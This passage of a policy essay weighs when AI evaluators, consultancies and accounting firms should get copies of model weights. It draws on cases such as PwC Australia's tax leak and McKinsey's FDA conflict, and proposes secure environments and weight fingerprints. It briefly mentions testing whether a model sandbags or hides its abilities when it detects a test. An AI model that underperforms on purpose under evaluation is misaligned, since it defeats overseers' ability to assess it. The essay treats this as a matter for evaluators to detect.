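They also did not test whether evaluators need a copy of the weights. Their probes used only recordings, which a developer can provide from its own computers, so the results don't support giving evaluators a copy.

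### A paid evaluator that also sells to rivals

Suppose a for-profit evaluation firm earns $10 million a year. A developer pays it $4 million of that to test new models, and two of the developer's rivals pay $3 million for its testing software. The firm now asks the developer for a copy of a new model's weights to find out whether the model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test.

Evaluation is a good purpose, and the firm has sensible reasons to want its own copy of the weights. With a copy, it could run tests without the developer watching, swapping in a safer model or cutting off access after a bad result. But the developer would lose control of its most valuable product to a company that does business with its rivals.

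As with the rival's request, the research would probably pass UK Biobank's test, but Article 40 of the Digital Services Act would exclude the firm. By Anthropic's criteria, a firm that gets 40% of its income from the developer is not independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require the firm to disclose both sources of income, but would not exclude it for being a business.

The developer should refuse to give the firm a copy of the weights and instead offer a secure environment, where it can meet most of the firm's concerns. The firm could run its tests on a computer that only it controls, so that the developer does not see them until the study is over. The firm could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. The developer would have to let an outside body check the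 released model's fingerprint, because it could otherwise supply a false one.

The firm should start with queries and recordings from the layer nearest the output. If it finds signs that the model is hiding its abilities, it can ask for more layers or permission to alter the model's internal states. An outside body should decide on that request.

The way the firm is paid and chosen also needs to change. Ideally, a central fund would pay it a fixed fee, and an outside body would decide who does the next evaluation. Neither exists yet. Until they do, the developer should pay the full fee before the tests begin and publish the amount, and a second team not chosen by the developer should repeat a random fifth of the tests. The firm can still do useful work on these terms, but nobody should call the firm independent.

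As a separate condition for the software business, the people who study the model should not work on the firm's products during the project or for some months afterwards. A large firm could manage this, but a firm with only 12 employees, where the same three researchers do everything, should have to choose between selling software to rivals and examining the model's internals.

Even separate teams may share a general lesson, such as a better way to detect when a model is pretending. Forbidding the firm from ever using that lesson would be wasteful, because better tests would make other models safer too. The firm should publish the method so that every developer gets it at the same time, but keep the recordings and trained probes inside the environment. Rivals could then benefit from better tests without paying for a look at their competitor's model.

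## Consultancies and accounting firms asking for access to model weights

A large consultancy or accounting firm has thousands of clients. In a single year it might advise an AI developer, two of the developer's rivals and the government department that oversees all three. What it learns from one client can help it win work from another. A client may also ask it to audit controls that its own consultants designed.

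No public evidence suggests that any of these firms has had a copy of a leading model's weights. But they have handled other people's secrets for decades, and three cases are public in enough detail to show what can go wrong.

### PA Consulting and the hospital records

In November 2011 the NHS Information Centre agreed to give PA Consulting pseudonymised records of hospital stays, outpatient appointments and emergency visits in England. PA's staff uploaded the records, which filled 27 DVDs, to Google's servers and searched them with BigQuery, a Google tool for very large datasets. PA later wrote that within two weeks it could produce interactive maps from the records in seconds.

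The public heard about this in March 2014, days after the news about the actuaries, when the MP Sarah Wollaston drew attention to PA's account of it. HSCIC replied that its predecessor had known that PA was using BigQuery, and that PA had confirmed in writing that no Google staff would have access to the data. There is no evidence that any did, and no regulator appears to have penalised PA.

PA therefore seems to have kept to its agreement, but two things about the case matter for model weights. First, the records ended up on the servers of a company that had never applied for them. A consultancy that stored a developer's weights with its usual cloud supplier might be handing them to Google or Amazon, which build competing models. Second, PA used the project to show what it could do with big data. A consultancy can sell the skill it gains from one client's data without passing on any records.

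The data holder could have asked more about PA's past. In 2008 PA lost a memory stick with details of about 84,000 prisoners in England and Wales, and the Home Office ended the contract.

### McKinsey, the drug regulator and the opioid makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. It has paid McKinsey more than $140 million since 2008, partly for advice on reorganising the office that monitors the safety of drugs already on sale. McKinsey also advised Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin.

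In April 2022 House Oversight Committee staff reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related subjects since 2010, some of them at the same time. The committee found that McKinsey had not told the FDA, although its contracts required it to disclose possible conflicts, and that its consultants had mentioned their government work when seeking business from Purdue.

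McKinsey answered that it had never advised the FDA on regulatory policy or on particular drugs. That may be true, but a consultant who helps reorganise a safety office still learns what its staff look for and how they make decisions. A drug company would pay for that knowledge even if the consultant never saw a file about its product.

In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal investigations into its work for Purdue, including the allegation that it had concealed its conflict of interest from the FDA. A former senior partner pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying records. Congress had passed a law in December 2022 ordering new conflict-of-interest rules for government contractors.

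The same overlap could easily arise in AI. A consultancy could help a government institute choose its tests for dangerous models and also help a developer prepare for those tests.

### PwC Australia and the tax plans

From 2013, the Australian Treasury consulted a PwC tax partner about planned laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. The partner signed confidentiality agreements, then passed details of the plans to colleagues. PwC used this information to approach multinationals with ways to avoid the effects of a law that began in January 2016. The fees from the first stage were about A$2.5 million, according to an internal email.

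Australia's Tax Practitioners Board barred the partner for two years, and the decision became public in January 2023. The misconduct appeared to involve only the partner until May, when the Senate published emails showing that dozens of people at PwC had received or discussed the plans. The chief executive stepped down, the federal police opened an investigation, and PwC sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

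This is the clearest of the three cases, because the firm turned a client's secret into a product. It is also the most worrying for model weights, because nobody had to copy a large file and the public didn't find out for about seven years. A developer relying on a signed confidentiality agreement would have been no better protected than the Treasury was.

### How well the usual remedies work

Firms usually respond to these worries with an information barrier, which keeps the people working for one client away from those working for another. The two groups may have separate offices and files, and a compliance team that watches for contact between them.

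Judges have been sceptical of information barriers that a firm sets up in a hurry. KPMG audited Brunei's state investment agency and, from 1996, also helped its chairman, Prince Jefri, with a private lawsuit, learning a great deal about his finances. In 1998 the agency hired KPMG to help find out what had happened to its money while he was in charge. KPMG used different staff in a separate office, but the House of Lords stopped the work. It held that a firm in this position must show that there is no real risk of a leak, and doubted that a barrier created for one job could remove that risk among people used to working together.

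An information barrier within a firm is more believable if it existed before the client arrived and if someone outside the firm can inspect it. It still depends on staff not talking across it, and a partner who shares in the whole firm's profits gains from the work on both sides of it.

Banning auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit removes a conflict of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year amid accounting fraud. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the auditor of an American public company may not also keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or manage it. Other services, such as tax advice, need approval from the company's audit committee.

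The ban has not stopped every violation. In 2019 PwC's American firm paid about $7.9 million to settle charges that it had broken independence rules, including by helping to design an audit client's financial reporting software. The regulator could act because the rule was specific. If the law had only told auditors to be objective, PwC could have argued that its auditors met that standard.

Sarbanes-Oxley covers audits of accounts, so it does not stop a firm from designing an AI developer's safety controls and then auditing them. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer model. A firm that audits a very large platform must not have sold it other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result. Large accounting firms carried out many of the first audits under these terms, so an AI developer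 could reasonably ask for the same terms.

Rotation rules are meant to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. In the United States the lead partner must change every five years, while EU law generally makes large companies change firms after ten, with some extensions. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020, which is an argument for changing sooner. But each new firm given access to model weights adds another group of people who know the developer's secrets, so rotating partners would be safer than rotating firms, at least for work on a model's internals.

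Liability gives a firm a reason to enforce its own rules. A client can sue for a breach of confidence or a careless audit. Scandal can also ruin a firm, as Enron did Arthur Andersen. But consultancies often limit their liability by contract, and people outside the contract may have no claim. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords ruled that a company's auditors generally owe no duty of care to investors who buy its shares in reliance on the accounts. Someone harmed by an AI model that an auditor had called well controlled might be in an even weaker position.

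### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that a developer should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord created no new legal duties.

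On 3 December the White House announced that each company is to hire its auditor by the end of the month, have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The auditor's job is also unclear. In September, it was to assess whether the controls work, which is a familiar task for an accounting firm. In December, the White House referred to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Taken literally, that would require the auditor to test the models.

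| Company | Outside assessors it has named | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR and Accenture | "employee-like access" for METR; no public details for Accenture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | internal resources, depending on the study |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | apparently none yet under the accord | not known |

OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. None is an accounting firm or consultancy. They work inside OpenAI and, depending on the study, can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

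Apollo has agreed not to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, a condition that an accountant would recognise. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The right to disclose refusals is a good term for any auditor because it lets readers see where the company would not confirm what its own staff said.

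The accord has no independence terms. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Another auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

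Without such terms, a firm can advise a developer on how to satisfy the accord and then audit the result. EY sells both services. In November one of its risk consulting partners published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026). Publishing advice is fine, but a firm that designs a developer's controls should not also check them.

Large firms also have commercial ties to the developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping companies adopt Anthropic's models, and Anthropic also pays it as an evaluator. This does not show that Accenture's evaluations are biased, but the Digital Services Act's rule would at least require someone to ask whether the two jobs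 were related.

EY has long audited the accounts of both Google's parent company and Meta. Investors rarely object to its detailed knowledge of both companies' finances, because professional rules protect that information and EY has strong reasons to follow them. A model's design is more useful to a competitor than accounting details such as travel expenses, so the same trust should not automatically extend to it.

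### The case for using large firms

The best argument for using these firms is that they have enough staff to do the work. METR and Redwood sent three people to investigate the Hugging Face attack, whereas the four largest accounting firms together employ more than a million. PwC tested roughly 300 releases of NHS data in six weeks for Partridge's review. Few AI evaluators could check that many records at six developers at once.

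Accounting firms also have experience checking whether a company does what its policies require. An auditor picks a sample of decisions, asks for the evidence behind each one and reports the gaps. The firms carry insurance, belong to professions that can discipline them and would survive losing one client. A developer that provides 40% of a small evaluator's income might provide far less than 1% of a large firm's. The partner in charge of the account may still depend on it heavily, so the firm should not tie that partner's pay to keeping the client.

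The weakness of consultancies and accounting firms is their limited knowledge of AI. Desai accepts that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence, but that neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job. The standards that accountants would normally audit against are not much help either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, mostly predate today's general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems. A developer could meet such a standard and still have a model that deceives its users.

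Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. An accounting firm could check the records and security, and a specialist such as Apollo could test the model. The accounting firm, which has more clients, would then have less access to the model than the specialist.

### Why most audits do not need the weights

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a developer's whole organisation, including its security, computing hardware and decision-making, because testing a model in isolation can miss serious risks. Most of that work requires more access to documents and people but no access to the weights.

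| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who could copy the weights? | staff permissions, access logs, attempts to break in | none |
| Did the developer run the safety tests it promised? | test records, release dates, interviews | none |
| Did the board hear about serious incidents? | minutes and incident reports | none |
| Does the model help with dangerous requests? | queries, with outer safeguards relaxed | none |
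| Is the released model the one that was tested? | digital fingerprints of both files | the auditor watches the developer compute them |
| Does the model hide its abilities? | recordings and changes to internal states | supervised, in a secure environment |

Such firms already assess AI companies' policies and processes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management under ISO/IEC 42001, for example. Desai describes a new service that combines an accountant's report on a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. An auditor can do those tests by using the agents, which doesn't require access to the model weights.

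A security auditor has a particular reason not to ask for a copy of the model weights. Each copy is another that could be stolen, so taking one would weaken the security the auditor is checking.

### A consultancy with an unnamed client

Suppose a consultancy asks a developer for a copy of a new model's weights to find out how easily someone could train away the safeguards. It says that a client is paying for the study but that it has promised not to name the client.

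A consultancy may have an honest reason for not naming its client. The client may be a bank that is secretly considering buying a company that depends on the model. But it may also be a rival developer, or an investor who hopes to profit if the developer's share price falls. The consultancy would run the same tests for all of them, so the description of the research does not reveal who will benefit.

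That makes a rule based on purpose hard to apply to the request. If the consultancy agreed to publish, the study could pass UK Biobank's test, with AI safety in place of health. UK Biobank approved ReMark, a consultancy whose clients were insurers. Under the Care Act's rule, an access committee would have to decide whether the purpose was solely commercial without knowing whose purpose it was. A European health data access body would also examine the purpose and expected benefit, and would have good reason to ask who was paying.

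Other rules would reveal the client's name. Vivli publishes applicants' funding sources, so the client would have to accept being named or abandon the application. YODA's conflict of interest forms might also reveal the name, and YODA would refuse a commercial project anyway. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the consultancy would have to disclose its funding and would probably fail the independence test.

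The Northern District of California's model protective order fits this case best. An outside expert who wants to see a competitor's secrets must list everyone who has paid for their work in the field during the previous five years. If a duty of confidence prevents the expert from naming someone, the expert gives what information they can and the two sides discuss it. The list covers both former and current clients, and a consultancy is likely to have many of each.

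The developer should refuse the request as it stands. If the consultancy can't name its client publicly, it could identify the client in confidence to the outside body that decides on access. If the client won't allow that, it should get only the access any paying customer gets.

Knowing who the client is would then settle much of the rest of the decision. A bank needs to know how the model behaves, and could rely on a report from an evaluator who had already tested the safeguards. A rival developer should face the same limits as if it had applied directly, since otherwise any developer could avoid them by hiring a consultancy. An investor betting on the share price should be refused, because it could profit from early knowledge of a flaw whether or not anyone fixed it.

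Even for an acceptable client, the consultancy does not need its own copy of the weights. It could try to train away the safeguards in a secure environment on the developer's computers and leave the altered model there. The contract should name the staff who take part, bar them from working for other AI developers for a fixed period, and forbid the firm from moving any material to another cloud supplier. The client should receive only the final report, at the same time as the developer. The firm should also accept liability for a leak without the low cap it would normally ask for, and it should be willing to agree to all these terms if it trusts its own information barriers.
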